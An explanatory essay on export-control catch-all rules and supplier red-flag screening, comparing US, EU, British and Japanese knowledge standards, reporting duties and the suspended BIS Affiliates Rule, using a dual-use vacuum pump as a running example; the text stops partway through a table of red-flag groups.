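# Supplier Red-Flag Screening and Catch-All Controls in Export Enforcement

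## Why export controls depend on what sellers notice

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software, technology or services abroad. Governments use them to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and other military equipment away from hostile states and armed groups. Much of what goes into such weapons also has ordinary industrial uses, and officials see only a small part of the trade in it, so the law relies on sellers to notice suspicious orders. A red flag is an abnormal circumstance in a transaction that should make a seller suspect a forbidden use, user or destination. *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson, 2000), a talk by a US Commerce Department licensing analyst, gives the example of a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer. A catch-all control requires a licence even for an item on no control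 list when the seller knows or suspects that the buyer intends a forbidden use, or when the government has told the seller so.

### One pump, two uses

A food plant might use a vacuum pump to freeze-dry coffee. A uranium enrichment plant needs vacuum pumps too, because the centrifuges that separate uranium isotopes spin so fast that their rotors must turn in a near-vacuum. The pump is a dual-use item, which *Controls on security-related international transfers* (Anthony, Bauer and Wetter, 2008) defines as one that was not designed or developed specifically for military use but can serve a weapon programme.

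The pump's end user is the party that finally runs it, and its end use is the job it does for that party. The order may omit or misstate either one. A trading company may buy the pump, a freight forwarder may ship it and a third firm may take delivery, each in a different country. Diversion occurs when the pump leaves its declared route for a forbidden buyer or destination.

Governments use control lists to identify the pumps that concern them. Four informal groups of supplier states agree on the entries: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons), the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and related technology). Members then write the entries into their own law. The EU's list is based on all four, according to *Dual-Use Items*, a guide from Austria's economy ministry (BMWET). An entry rarely covers a whole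 class of product. For example, Japan's list includes vacuum pumps under its nuclear heading, but a separate ministerial order sets the functions and specifications that determine which pumps are controlled, as *Security Export Control Guidance* (2025), from Japan's trade ministry (METI), explains.

A pump that meets the specification needs a licence, and the exporter must tell the government who wants it and why. In the US procedure that Nilsson described, the Commerce Department sends the application to other agencies, usually Defense, Energy and State, and the intelligence services often take part. The reviewers consider whether the item suits the stated end use, what it could contribute to a weapon, the records of the applicant and end user, and how likely diversion is.

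### What the lists leave out

Officials review few export sales individually. Nilsson estimated that more than 95 per cent of US exports fell under the regulations but appeared on no list. That figure is about 25 years old, but recent European data show a similar pattern. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) counts more than 1,800 listed items, but authorised dual-use trade came to €57.3 billion in 2022, or 2 per cent of EU goods exports. Officials seldom reviewed individual sales even within that 2 per cent. About 87 per cent of the 138,764 authorisations and notifications were uses of general authorisations, under which an exporter who meets standing conditions notifies or registers with the authorities and ships. Individual licences, which cover one exporter and one foreign buyer, accounted for €17.1 billion, roughly 0.6 per cent of all goods exports.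 Member states refused 813 requests.

Listing does not guarantee a review in the United States either. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Reforms Sought by Key Lawmaker* summarises a report by Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who found that nearly 98 per cent of the listed items exported to China in 2020 went without a licence. McCaul meant this as a criticism of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US controls on dual-use exports. The figure also reflects the US rules, under which the need for a licence depends on the destination as well as the item.

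A buyer for a weapons programme can exploit this by ordering goods that are not on the control list. If the list covers pumps above a certain performance level, the buyer can ask for pumps slightly below it and perhaps order more of them. The Arms Control Association's *How the Private Sector Can Do More to Prevent Illicit Trade*, which draws on two years of British outreach to exporters, gives some evidence of how common this tactic is. Every nuclear-related case that a UN panel monitoring sanctions on Iran investigated for its 2013 report involved at least some items that the relevant Security Council resolution did not list, including valves and industrial control systems.

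Adding items to the control list does not work very well as a remedy. Most of the world's large factories use industrial control systems. The Arms Control Association argues that requiring licenses for all these systems because a handful of sites might misuse them would be impractical and fit poorly with open trade. It would also overwhelm licensing officers.

Intermediaries open a second gap, which also affects listed goods. An end user can sign a false certificate, or a front company in a trading hub can pose as the end user. If the licensing officer knows nothing against the names on the form, the officer issues the licence and the goods are diverted afterwards. Sato (2019), in *Overview of Japan's Security Export Control System*, describes a case in which the manufacturer saw only a domestic customer. A Japanese company bought carbon fibre domestically and exported it in January 2010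 with papers that named the wrong destination country. A court fined the company and its employees one million yen each in 2015, and the trade ministry then barred the company from exporting for four months.

In another of Sato's cases, a government ministry in Japan sent old equipment for disposal. Instead of being crushed, an aircraft-mounted infrared camera passed through several firms to a household-appliance dealer, who auctioned it online. A foreign student at a Tokyo university won the auction and exported the camera without a licence. The dealer probably did not know that the camera was a controlled item, and a seller who does not know what a product is can hardly judge who should have it.

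The seller usually sees details of a transaction that nobody else sees. A vacuum pump maker, for example, reads the first e-mail and learns the quantity and the stated purpose. It can ask why a coffee plant needs such a deep vacuum. If the pump is on a control list, officials learn of the order only when the export license application arrives. If the pump is unlisted, they may never learn of it.

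Sellers know what has been ordered, but they usually don't know who the buyer is acting for, which the government sometimes does. This gap causes much of the difficulty in relying on sellers to detect suspicious orders. Stewart (2012), in *Antiproliferation*, argues that almost all firms would avoid direct involvement in weapons proliferation if they could, but that they often lack the systems, expertise and information to recognise it. American exporters similarly complained, when the catch-all rules were introduced, that they did not know which foreign parties concerned the US government. Nilsson recalled that the government responded with a procedure for telling them, which was the origin of what exporters now call an "is informed" notice.

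### How catch-all controls arose

Catch-all controls predate the crisis that spread them. Nilsson said that US officials realised in the 1970s that one of the broadest control systems in the world did not stop weapons makers from using common goods that needed no licence. In the early 1980s the United States therefore introduced a catch-all for nuclear end uses, which applied controls based on an item's use and user, regardless of its capabilities.

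The United States extended a nuclear export rule to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons because of Iraq. Before and during the Gulf War of 1991, US officials discovered that Iraq had used low-level dual-use goods to make these weapons. President George H. W. Bush's administration announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative on 13 December 1990, according to *Sensitive U.S. Exports to WMD Procurement Agents in Iraq*, testimony from the Wisconsin Project, which tracks the spread of such weapons. In its statement on the initiative, the White House said it would require licences for exports that might assist missile, chemical or biological programmes, and noted that an equivalent nuclear rule already existed. The regulations followed on 7 March 1991. They covered the activities of US exporters and citizens who "know or are informed" that their efforts will assist such a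 programme (White House, 1991). The White House cited Saddam Hussein's chemical attacks and Scud missiles as the reason.

The White House announced the initiative a year before the Soviet Union ceased to exist. This counts against the account in *Historical Background of Export Control Development in Selected Countries and Regions* (Aoi 2016), which attributes the initiative to the Soviet collapse and the fear that weapons technology would leak from it. The thaw in the Cold War did matter, because Western governments were cutting their control lists. The number of individual licences that the Commerce Department processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to fewer than 13,000 in 1999. The announcement also promised exporters faster decisions and a presumption of approval. Nilsson called the catch-all the tool that balanced decontrol against the danger of proliferation. In practice, it moved part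 of the job of judging a sale from the licensing officer to the exporter.

Iraq obtained sensitive goods with government approval as well as through gaps in control lists. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* analysed the Commerce Department's own records and found that the department had licensed more than $1.5 billion of sensitive exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990, most of them dual-use. Officials knew the buyer and the claimed end use when they approved these exports. In Britain, companies such as Matrix Churchill sold arms and dual-use goods to Iraq in the 1980s with the government's endorsement, according to Aoi. A catch-all control does nothing about that kind of failure, because even if a seller raises a doubt, somebody in government still has to act on it.

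Washington pressed its allies to adopt similar rules, and several had embarrassments of their own. Germany tightened its law in 1990 and again in 1992, after the discovery that German firms had illegally supplied Iraq and Libya. Members of the European Community also had a reason to act together because, as Koutrakos (2000) points out in *The Reform of Common Rules on Exports of Dual-Use Goods*, an exporter in a single market could send goods to whichever member state had the laxest rules and re-export them from there. Aoi dates the European catch-all to 1994 and Sato to 1995, because the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 3381/94* (1994) is dated 19 December 1994 but applied from 1 July 1995. Japan followed in 1996, according to Aoi. Sato's slide dates the full Japanese version to 2022, evidently a misprint for 2002, since the talk took place in 2019.

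After the Gulf War revealed the full extent of Iraq's nuclear procurement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a list of dual-use goods to its older list of specifically nuclear ones. Stewart, in a chapter on nuclear trade controls, judges the reforms of the period real but too narrow. Governments preferred ad hoc and voluntary measures to a universal treaty, largely because they prioritized the indefinite extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States outside the supplier groups therefore had no general obligation to control exports.

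That changed after the exposure of the black-market network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold enrichment technology. At the United Nations on 23 September 2003, President George W. Bush called for a new resolution, as SIPRI's *Appendix 11A* recounts, and the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004. It requires all states, whether or not they belong to a supplier group, to maintain export, trans-shipment and end-user controls, with penalties for violations. It also calls on governments to find ways to work with industry and inform it of its obligations.

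*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) requires controls over weapons, their means of delivery and "related materials", which it defines as goods that treaties, multilateral arrangements or national lists already cover. An unlisted pump falls outside that definition, so writers who cite the resolution as the global basis for catch-all controls go further than its text. However, *All About Operative Paragraph 3 (c) and (d)* (2024), from the UN research institute UNICRI, shows "catch all clause" as a separate item in the matrix that the resolution's committee uses to record each state's measures. The Council has extended the committee's mandate to November 2032, as WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal 'shows Security Council flexibility'* (2022) reported. A state without a catch-all therefore has a blank in its record, though the resolution does not expressly oblige it to adopt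 one. The resolution is also about non-state actors, whereas the buyer that set off the reforms of the 1990s was a government.

### Check, refuse, apply, report

Suppose the pump maker receives a doubtful order. Saying that the law expects it to "be vigilant" doesn't specify which of four things it must do. It may have to check who the customer is and what the pump is for. It may have to refuse the sale. It may have to apply for a licence and wait for the government to decide. Or it may have to report the customer to the authorities, whether or not a sale follows.

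Countries combine these duties differently. The American rule that Nilsson described is essentially a duty to apply. An exporter who knows of a forbidden end use, or whom the government has informed of one, must seek a licence before shipping. Another rule forbids US persons from knowingly supporting a weapons programme, which amounts to a duty to refuse. In Austria, which applies the EU regulation, an exporter who is aware of a forbidden end use must report it to the ministry before the export. Japan places more emphasis on checking. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025), a Tokyo law firm, described amendments that require exporters of certain goods to countries outside a trusted group to confirm the intended use and the end user, and to obtain a permit if either meets the conditions in the rules.

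The differences matter because a firm can fulfil one duty and neglect the others. A pump maker that checks an order, becomes suspicious and declines it has kept its own product out of the centrifuge hall. If it tells nobody, the buyer can send the same enquiry to the next manufacturer, perhaps under a new company name and with a more convincing account of what the pumps are for. The Arms Control Association says the details in such enquiries could be very valuable intelligence for governments, but it expects some firms to withhold them for fear of prosecution, even if they sold nothing.

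## When the law obliges a seller to check, stop or report

A US pump maker that receives a suspicious order for an unlisted pump must look into it. If its concerns remain, it must either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait for a response. If it refuses the order, US export rules generally don't require it to tell the government about the buyer, though there are exceptions for sanctions, military goods and statements the seller has already made to the government. An exporter in the EU does have a duty to notify the authorities, but only about goods it still proposes to export.

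### The American end-use rules

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, allow a sale without a licence unless some provision requires one. BIS's *Part 736* gathers the main requirements into ten general prohibitions. General Prohibition Five, the catch-all, forbids anyone without a licence to knowingly export any item subject to the EAR, listed or not, to an end use or end user that part 744 prohibits.

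Part 744 begins with nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons activities, according to BIS's *§ 744.1 General provisions*. Later sections cover military and military-intelligence customers, supercomputers and the production of advanced chips. The newest control covers data centres that serve companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Many of these sections apply only to certain destinations, so the seller needs to know where the pump is going as well as what it is for. Part 744 also provides for the Entity List of foreign parties. Exports to them need a licence, which BIS usually refuses.

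The rules so far apply to items, but Section 744.6 regulates what US persons do. It covers cases where nothing subject to the EAR moves, such as an American engineer installing a German pump in an enrichment plant, or an American broker arranging the pump's shipment from Hamburg. According to the eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations), a US person needs a licence to "support" work on nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, whole plants for making chemical-weapon precursors, or military intelligence. The rule applies worldwide for chemical and biological weapons, and only to particular countries for the other headings. For military intelligence, those countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus two groups of countries under stricter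 controls.

Support includes shipping foreign goods to such a use, facilitating the shipment, and performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" it. Because of the word "may", the engineer does not have to know that the pump will enrich uranium for a bomb, only that the job may help somebody who is building one. BIS will deny the engineer a licence if the support would make a material contribution to weapons of mass destruction, and it presumes denial for support to military intelligence.

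### What counts as knowing

Most of these rules depend on the word "know", which the EAR define more broadly than everyday speech does. Knowledge of a circumstance includes positive knowledge that it exists or is substantially certain to occur. It also includes "an awareness of a high probability" of either, as quoted in a GW Thompson Law commentary on an enforcement case. BIS infers this awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts they knew or wilfully avoided learning the facts. Variants such as "reason to know" and "reason to believe" mean the same as "know".

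If the coffee company asks whether the pump can tolerate uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment centrifuges, and the sales manager deletes the e-mail and ships the pump, that is conscious disregard. If the manager had instead told the sales team never to ask customers what the pumps were for, that would be wilful avoidance. Lack of certainty does not excuse the seller in either case. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law-school blog, describes the high-probability test as an equal alternative to actual knowledge and warns manufacturers whose products have turned up on battlefields to expect regulators to use it.

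A company can also know something that none of its managers know, because an employee's knowledge can count as the firm's own, as BIS points out in its "Know Your Customer" guidance. If a junior salesperson reads the e-mail about uranium hexafluoride and doesn't recognize it as a warning sign, the firm may still have had the information it needed. BIS may treat the lack of a procedure for passing such information to managers as a form of self-blinding.

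GW Thompson Law discusses a case in which BIS concluded that Unisol, which had sold and transferred cameras, knew its conduct was illegal. BIS based this conclusion on a notification about the problem that Unisol had received from another company. The charging letter did not address whether anyone at Unisol had read the warning. The law firm doubts that an outside warning should establish knowledge by itself. That doubt seems fair, because a company does not learn anything from a message nobody there has read, though the case would be different if the company had arranged not to read it.

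### Red flags and the duty to ask

Under the EAR guidance, a seller who sees no red flag can normally rely on what the customer says and repeat it in export documents. The seller has no duty to "go behind" the customer's account unless another rule expressly creates one. Once a red flag appears in information that reaches the firm, the seller must check the suspicious circumstance and ask about the end use, the end user or the final destination.

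BIS calls inquiring into red flags a duty, yet it says in introducing the same guidance that the guidance does not change or interpret the EAR. The duty gets its legal force from the definition of knowledge. A seller who ships without resolving a red flag risks BIS later treating it as having known. Inquiring therefore helps the seller show that it did not know. A seller who asks, gets a satisfactory explanation and has no other reason for concern may go ahead.

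If the inquiry does not resolve the concern, BIS gives the seller two options. The seller can refrain from the transaction, or it can submit all the relevant information to BIS, in a licence application or another form that BIS specifies, and wait. The second option alerts the government to the buyer, but it is for sellers who still hope to make the sale. A seller who refrains has done everything the guidance asks, and BIS may never hear of the buyer.

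General Prohibition Ten applies when the seller knows that someone has broken the rules, is about to or intends to. Nobody who knows this may sell, finance, store, transport or service the item concerned. BIS's *Part 764* repeats the ban in § 764.2(e) and extends it to negotiations that would facilitate any of these activities. Suppose the pump has already gone to the enrichment plant and the plant now wants a new seal. The manufacturer may not supply one, even if it sold the pump in good faith. A shipping agent or a bank that learns the facts faces the same prohibition. Everyone who knows must stop, and no licence exception lifts the prohibition, but it does not require them to report what they know.

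### "Is informed" notices

The catch-all's other trigger is a notice from BIS. For the activities of US persons, BIS can notify one company, amend the regulations or publish a separate notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, may notify an individual company. A signed written version must follow any oral notice within two working days.

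BIS needs less evidence to send a notice than to prove that a seller knew. BIS need only state in the notice that an activity "could involve" support for a forbidden end use. The government can therefore act on intelligence it cannot share, telling the pump maker to stop without explaining what it has learned about the coffee company. But a company that has received no notice must still comply with the knowledge-based rule.

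A notice to one company also leaves its competitors uninformed. BIS can avoid this by informing everyone, as it has done for chipmaking in § 744.6(c)(2) of the eCFR. Under that paragraph, US persons need a licence to ship or service various foreign items for chip production in China, Macau and other arms-embargoed destinations. For some kinds of semiconductor equipment, the requirement applies regardless of end use or end user, so it works much like a list-based control. For certain other items, US persons need a licence if they know that a Chinese-headquartered company's plant makes chips but don't know whether it makes advanced ones.

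### Whether a seller must report a refused buyer

The EAR contain no general duty to report a buyer whose order the seller has refused. Under the closest provision, section 764.4, a person who learns that a violation has occurred or may occur "may notify" the Office of Export Enforcement, the investigative arm of BIS. BIS adds that a failure to report may lead to unwarranted licences or to exports without the necessary ones. It also states expressly that the provision is not one of the "reporting requirements" whose breach is a violation, so the drafters evidently considered making reporting compulsory and decided against it.

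The permission to report covers most suspicious buyers. Soliciting or attempting a violation is itself a violation under § 764.2(c), so a front company that tries to buy a pump for a centrifuge plant may have broken US rules even if the manufacturer refuses the sale. The manufacturer may report the attempt or delete the enquiry without reporting it.

BIS presses companies to disclose their own violations. This disclosure is also voluntary, but deliberately concealing a significant apparent violation counts against a company when BIS considers a sanction. A company that refused the order and broke no rule has no violation of its own to disclose.

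There is one duty to speak within the EAR that could reach a refused buyer. Under § 764.2(g)(2), a statement to BIS or another agency remains in effect after the company makes it. If the pump maker has named the coffee company as end user in a licence application and then learns that the pump is bound for somewhere else, it must notify BIS in writing immediately. The duty depends on the earlier statement. A seller who becomes suspicious at the first e-mail, before it has filed anything, has made no statement to correct. (Section 764.4 also refers to special reporting requirements for items that may have reached Libya illegally before the US embargo ended.)

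Sanctions law goes further by requiring a report from any US person who rejects a transaction because it would violate the economic sanctions rules of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). CustomsMobile's *§ 501.604* reproduces the reporting rule, which expressly includes sales of goods and services. The report is due within 10 business days, as OFAC's *If I reject a transaction or block property* confirms. It must describe the transaction and the parties, identify the sanctions target, and include relevant documents such as invoices and payment instructions. A separate procedure governs property that the sanctions require a US person to freeze.

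Many companies seem to have thought this reporting duty applied only to banks. When OFAC widened it in 2019, several commenters asked whether it applied to other businesses, and OFAC confirmed in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024) that it covers all US persons. Commenters had also predicted a very large number of reports from ordinary companies. OFAC answered that it had not received many from non-financial institutions compared with financial ones, and took this as a sign that the burden was tolerable. The low number could also mean that manufacturers do not know about the duty or ignore it, which OFAC's reply does not rule out.

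Even if every seller complied fully, many suspicious buyers would go unreported. The sanctions reporting duty applies only when the sale would violate sanctions, for instance because the customer is acting for a sanctioned party. If the pump maker finds the coffee company's story unconvincing but cannot connect it to a sanctions programme, it has no rejected transaction to report.

The exception for military goods comes from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which the State Department administers. It has a lower threshold of knowledge but covers fewer products. Torres Trade Law explains that anyone who knows, or has reason to know, of a proposed or actual transfer of defence articles or services to a proscribed country "must immediately inform" the department. The proscribed countries include China, Russia and more than 20 others. The duty covers some proposed sales, if the proposal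 is detailed enough, so a seller who refuses an order may still have to report it. The rule does not apply to a dual-use vacuum pump, because the pump is not a defence article.

US law thus requires a report mainly when the seller can match the buyer or the product to something the government has already identified, either a sanctions target or a weapon bound for a proscribed country. Reporting is voluntary when the seller has only a suspicion about an unknown firm, and the government is least likely to know about these buyers.

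### The European rule and its national versions

Article 4 of Regulation (EU) 2021/821, the EU's dual-use regulation, treats what the authorities know separately from what the exporter knows. Under paragraph 1, an exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted dual-use item if the national authority has told it that the item is or may be intended for one of three uses. The first is work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or on missiles that can deliver them. The second is a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, which means incorporating the item into military goods or using it as equipment or unfinished material to produce them. The third is use as a part for military goods exported from the EU without authorisation.

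Paragraph 2 covers the exporter who finds out for itself. If it is aware that an item it proposes to export is intended for any of these uses, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require authorisation. The EAR have no equivalent duty to report. The duty covers only items the exporter "proposes to export", so on the wording it appears to lapse once the pump maker has declined the order.

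"Aware" is also narrower than the American "know". Under the European Commission's 2024 guidelines on cyber-surveillance exports, awareness means positive knowledge of the intended misuse, and a mere possibility is not enough, although an exporter cannot simply remain passive. An exporter who thinks a forbidden use fairly likely could therefore have knowledge under American law without being aware under EU law.

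Article 4(3) allows member states to fill part of this gap by requiring authorisation when the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" one of the listed uses. According to the Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union in May 2026, 15 of the 27 states have done so: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden. Belgium has the rule only in Flanders and Wallonia. The other 11 states, including Germany, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Poland, have not adopted it.

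The count slightly overstates the agreement among the 15. Most use nearly identical wording taken from the regulation. Bulgaria is listed as "yes", but the provision cited for it requires authorisation where the conditions of Articles 4, 5, 9 or 10 are met and does not mention suspicion.

Article 5 applies the same structure to unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The authority can inform the exporter of such a use, and an exporter that learns of one through its own due diligence must notify the authority. Nine states extend this rule to exporters that only suspect such a use, with Belgium again doing so in part. Six states, including Austria and Finland, require authorisation when an exporter suspects a weapons use but not when it suspects repression.

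Articles 9 and 10 deal with concerns that only some member states share. Article 9 lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights, including through a national list. Article 10 lets other member states rely on that list by requiring their exporters to get authorisation for an item on it if their own authority informs them that the item may be intended for a use of concern.

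### Britain and Japan

Great Britain kept an older EU regulation, No 428/2009, as domestic law after Brexit, while the EU's 2021 regulation applies in Northern Ireland. For weapons of mass destruction, the British rules use all three triggers. An exporter needs a licence if the government has informed it of a forbidden use, and it must notify the government if it is aware of one. Under the Export Control Order 2008, an exporter that has grounds for suspicion also needs a licence, unless it has made all reasonable enquiries and is satisfied that the goods will not be put to such a use. This exception puts into law roughly what BIS says in guidance, that a seller can resolve its own suspicions, but only by making enquiries.

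The British military end-use control relies more on the government. Since May 2022 it has extended to unlisted goods for the armed forces, police or security services of embargoed destinations, which include China. This broader control applies when the government informs the exporter, so a manufacturer does not have to guess whether a Chinese university laboratory is working for the army. However, it depends on officials hearing about the order in time.

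Japan has one catch-all for weapons of mass destruction and another for conventional arms. Under both, the trade ministry can require a permit by notifying the exporter, and the exporter must also check the intended use and the end user. For weapons of mass destruction, the exporter needs a permit if the contract, other documents in its possession or messages from the buyer indicate that the goods will be used in such a programme, or that the user works or has worked on one. The ministry publishes a list of foreign end users to help with these checks. Because the test relies on identifiable documents and messages, it is easier to apply than a test of probability, but a buyer with tidy paperwork can also pass it more easily. Exports to a group of trusted countries, known as Group A, are exempt from these checks.

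The amendments that Anderson Mori & Tomotsune described took effect in October 2025. Previously, the conventional-arms checks applied only to countries under a UN arms embargo, and exports to most other destinations needed a permit only if the ministry had notified the exporter. The amendments extended the checks beyond those embargoed countries for certain sensitive unlisted goods. The ministry can now also send notices about exports to Group A countries, which addresses the risk that a buyer will route goods through a trusted country.

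The table compares the triggers. Every row except the one on military goods assumes that no control list already requires a licence for the item.

| Rule | What the seller must know | Uses or users that count | What the seller must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: EAR part 744 | Actual knowledge or awareness of a high probability, or a notice from BIS | Weapons of mass destruction; certain military, intelligence, chip and computing uses; parties on the Entity List | Apply for a licence or stop |
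| US: § 744.6 | That its work may assist the use, or a notice from BIS | Weapons of mass destruction; military intelligence in certain countries; some chipmaking | Apply for a licence or stop |
| US: General Prohibition Ten and § 764.2(e) | That a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended | Any violation of the EAR connected with the item | Stop all dealings with the item |
| US: sanctions rule § 501.604 | That the sale would violate sanctions | Any use or party that a sanctions programme forbids | Reject the sale and report it within 10 business days |
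| US: arms rule § 126.1(e)(2) | Knowledge or reason to know of a proposed or actual transfer | Defence articles or services for a proscribed country | Inform the State Department immediately |
| EU: Article 4(1) | What the authority has told it | Weapons of mass destruction; military use under an embargo; parts for illegally exported arms | Apply for authorisation |
| EU: Article 4(2) | Awareness of the intended use | The same | Notify the authority, which decides |
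| EU: Article 4(3), in 15 states and part of Belgium | Grounds for suspicion | The same | Apply for authorisation |
| Great Britain: weapons of mass destruction | A notice, awareness or grounds for suspicion | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their missiles | Notify if aware; apply if informed, or if enquiries do not remove the suspicion |
| Japan: catch-all controls | What documents and messages indicate, or a notice from the ministry | Weapons of mass destruction; conventional arms for certain goods and destinations | Check use and user; apply if either meets the conditions |

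### The Affiliates Rule

A listed company can set up a subsidiary whose name is not on the list. BIS tried to deal with this through the Affiliates Rule, issued on 29 September 2025. Egan, Fisch and colleagues explain in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the rule extended export restrictions to foreign entities owned 50 per cent or more by parties on the Entity List, the Military End User List or certain OFAC sanctions lists. Ownership can be direct or indirect, and the shares of several listed parties are added together. If one listed company owns 30 per cent of the pump maker's customer and another owns 25 per cent, the total is 55 per cent and the restrictions apply.

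Ordinarily a seller can rely on the customer's account until a red flag appears. In the Affiliates Rule, BIS added a red flag that applies when the seller knows that a foreign party to the sale has at least one listed owner. The seller then has "an affirmative duty to determine the percentage of ownership". If it cannot do so, it must obtain a licence where the restrictions on the owner would require one, unless an exception is available. A seller who has no idea that a listed company owns part of its customer does not have this duty.

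The rule was in force for only six weeks. The United States agreed to suspend it in a trade deal with China, which in return suspended new export controls on rare earths. The suspension began on 10 November 2025 and covered the affiliates of every listed party, Chinese or not. Egan and colleagues warned that the rule would return automatically a year later unless BIS acted. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, and that date still stood in early December 2026. Until the suspension ends, the 50 per cent test and the duty to establish ownership do not bind sellers, although a known link to a listed company can still be a reason for suspicion under the ordinary rules.

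### Vague tests and fixed lists

Exporters object that they cannot tell in advance what these tests require. No pump maker can calculate the probability that a coffee company is a front, and a prosecutor looking back on a diverted shipment will see the warning signs much more easily than the sales team did. In *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), BIS proposed to replace "high probability" with "more likely than not", to ask what a reasonable person would have known, and to create a safe harbour. BIS argued that the reasonable-person standard would help the public understand the definition.

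The 2004 proposal has not become the rule, and the definition in force in 2026 still infers knowledge from the disregard of facts "known to a person", a phrase the proposal would have removed. Exporters might not have gained much from the change anyway. A reasonable-person test would have been clearer, but it would also have made sellers liable for honestly failing to notice something obvious, whereas the current wording refers to disregard or avoidance. Only the safe harbour would have softened this wider liability.

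Inconsistent drafting can also create uncertainty. Section 744.6 includes Cambodia among the countries to which the military-intelligence restriction applies, but General Prohibition Seven, which summarises the same restriction, omits Cambodia in BIS's copy of April 2026. An exporter who reads only the summary will wrongly conclude that the restriction does not apply to Cambodia.

Precise rules also help buyers who want to evade them. A buyer can order a pump that falls just outside a published performance limit. Similarly, if the Affiliates Rule returns, a listed company can cut its stake in a subsidiary to 49 per cent to stay under the 50 per cent threshold. A rule that depends on what the seller knows gives the buyer no such number to aim for. Even a precise ownership rule can leave the seller unsure whether it applies, because the share register may be in a country that does not publish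 it.

Flexible wording makes a control harder to evade, which answers the complaint about vagueness better than the complaint about uneven application. Suppose pump makers in Austria and Germany receive the same doubtful enquiry, and each has grounds for suspicion but no positive knowledge. Article 4(3) requires the Austrian firm to seek authorisation. The German firm has no such duty under that article unless its authority has informed it, and the authority may not know that the enquiry exists. The buyer can exploit this difference by buying from the German firm. Wording can be flexible without neighbouring states in a single market setting different thresholds.

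## Screening an order for red flags

Suppose the coffee company orders 40 vacuum pumps through a trading company. The pump maker first classifies the pump and checks the names of everyone involved against government lists. It then finds out who owns those firms, asks whether a coffee company has any use for such pumps, and looks at the route, the payment and the delivery. This sequence is sensible, though the regulations don't fix it, because the classification determines what the later checks must look for and searching for a name takes far less work than investigating a business. *Know Your Customer Resources*, a set of BIS training slides by Kawasaki, Telesco and Bolz, reduces the job to three questions: whether the customer is on a US government list, whether the transaction makes sense, and whether there are any red flags.

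### The product, the names and the owners

The seller classifies the pump by finding its Export Control Classification Number, the code for an entry on the US control list. The code and the destination determine whether the pump needs a licence regardless of who buys it. The requirement can change while an order is pending. Since 19 November 2026, for example, advanced chips have needed a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the risk of diversion through those countries as the reason.

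If the pump matches no entry, it is "EAR99", the label for unlisted goods that fall under the regulations. The screening continues, because the catch-all may still apply.

Manufacturers outside the United States may first have to work out whether US rules cover their product. BIS claims authority over some foreign-made chip equipment if US technology went into it. Under one of its red flags, the seller must treat a foreign-made machine in the relevant categories as possibly subject to US control if it contains even one integrated circuit. In the Federal Register (2024), BIS explained that US tools are so common in chip factories that it presumes every chip came from a factory using at least one. Nothing the buyer says about its business can remove this red flag, because it depends on what the machine contains.

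The seller then checks names against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several lists from the Commerce, State and Treasury departments. The government updates it daily. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance*, BIS encourages sellers to search this list. The binding rule prohibits supplying a listed party without a licence, and the search is the practical way to comply with it. The pump maker should search for the coffee company, the trading company, the freight forwarder and anyone else who will receive the pumps. It should search again just before shipment, since a name may have been added after the seller quoted a price.

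A name search misses a listed company's subsidiary if the subsidiary trades under a different name. To find the connection, the seller has to ask who the shareholders are and, if any are companies, who owns them. The suspended Affiliates Rule would require this whenever the seller knows of a listed owner, even one with a stake below 50 per cent, as Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) notes. The suspension matters less for chip exporters, foreign chip foundries and data centres, because the November 2026 rule requires them to look for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in China and other arms-embargoed destinations.

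### What each group of red flags tests

After these checks, the seller has to use judgement. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* gives examples of red flags that should make a seller suspicious. It listed 29 in May 2026, and the numbers below follow that list. The November 2026 rule amended part 732 and, according to Morrison Foerster, removed the control-list entry for AI model weights. Flag 28, a warning to cloud providers, depends on that entry, and flag 29 is the ownership flag from the suspended Affiliates Rule, so both are worth checking against the current text before citing them.

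BIS does not sort the flags, but they fall into groups according to what they test.

| What the flags test | Numbers | An example |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's identity and activities | 4, 15, 17, 18, 21, 27 | The customer has little or no business background |
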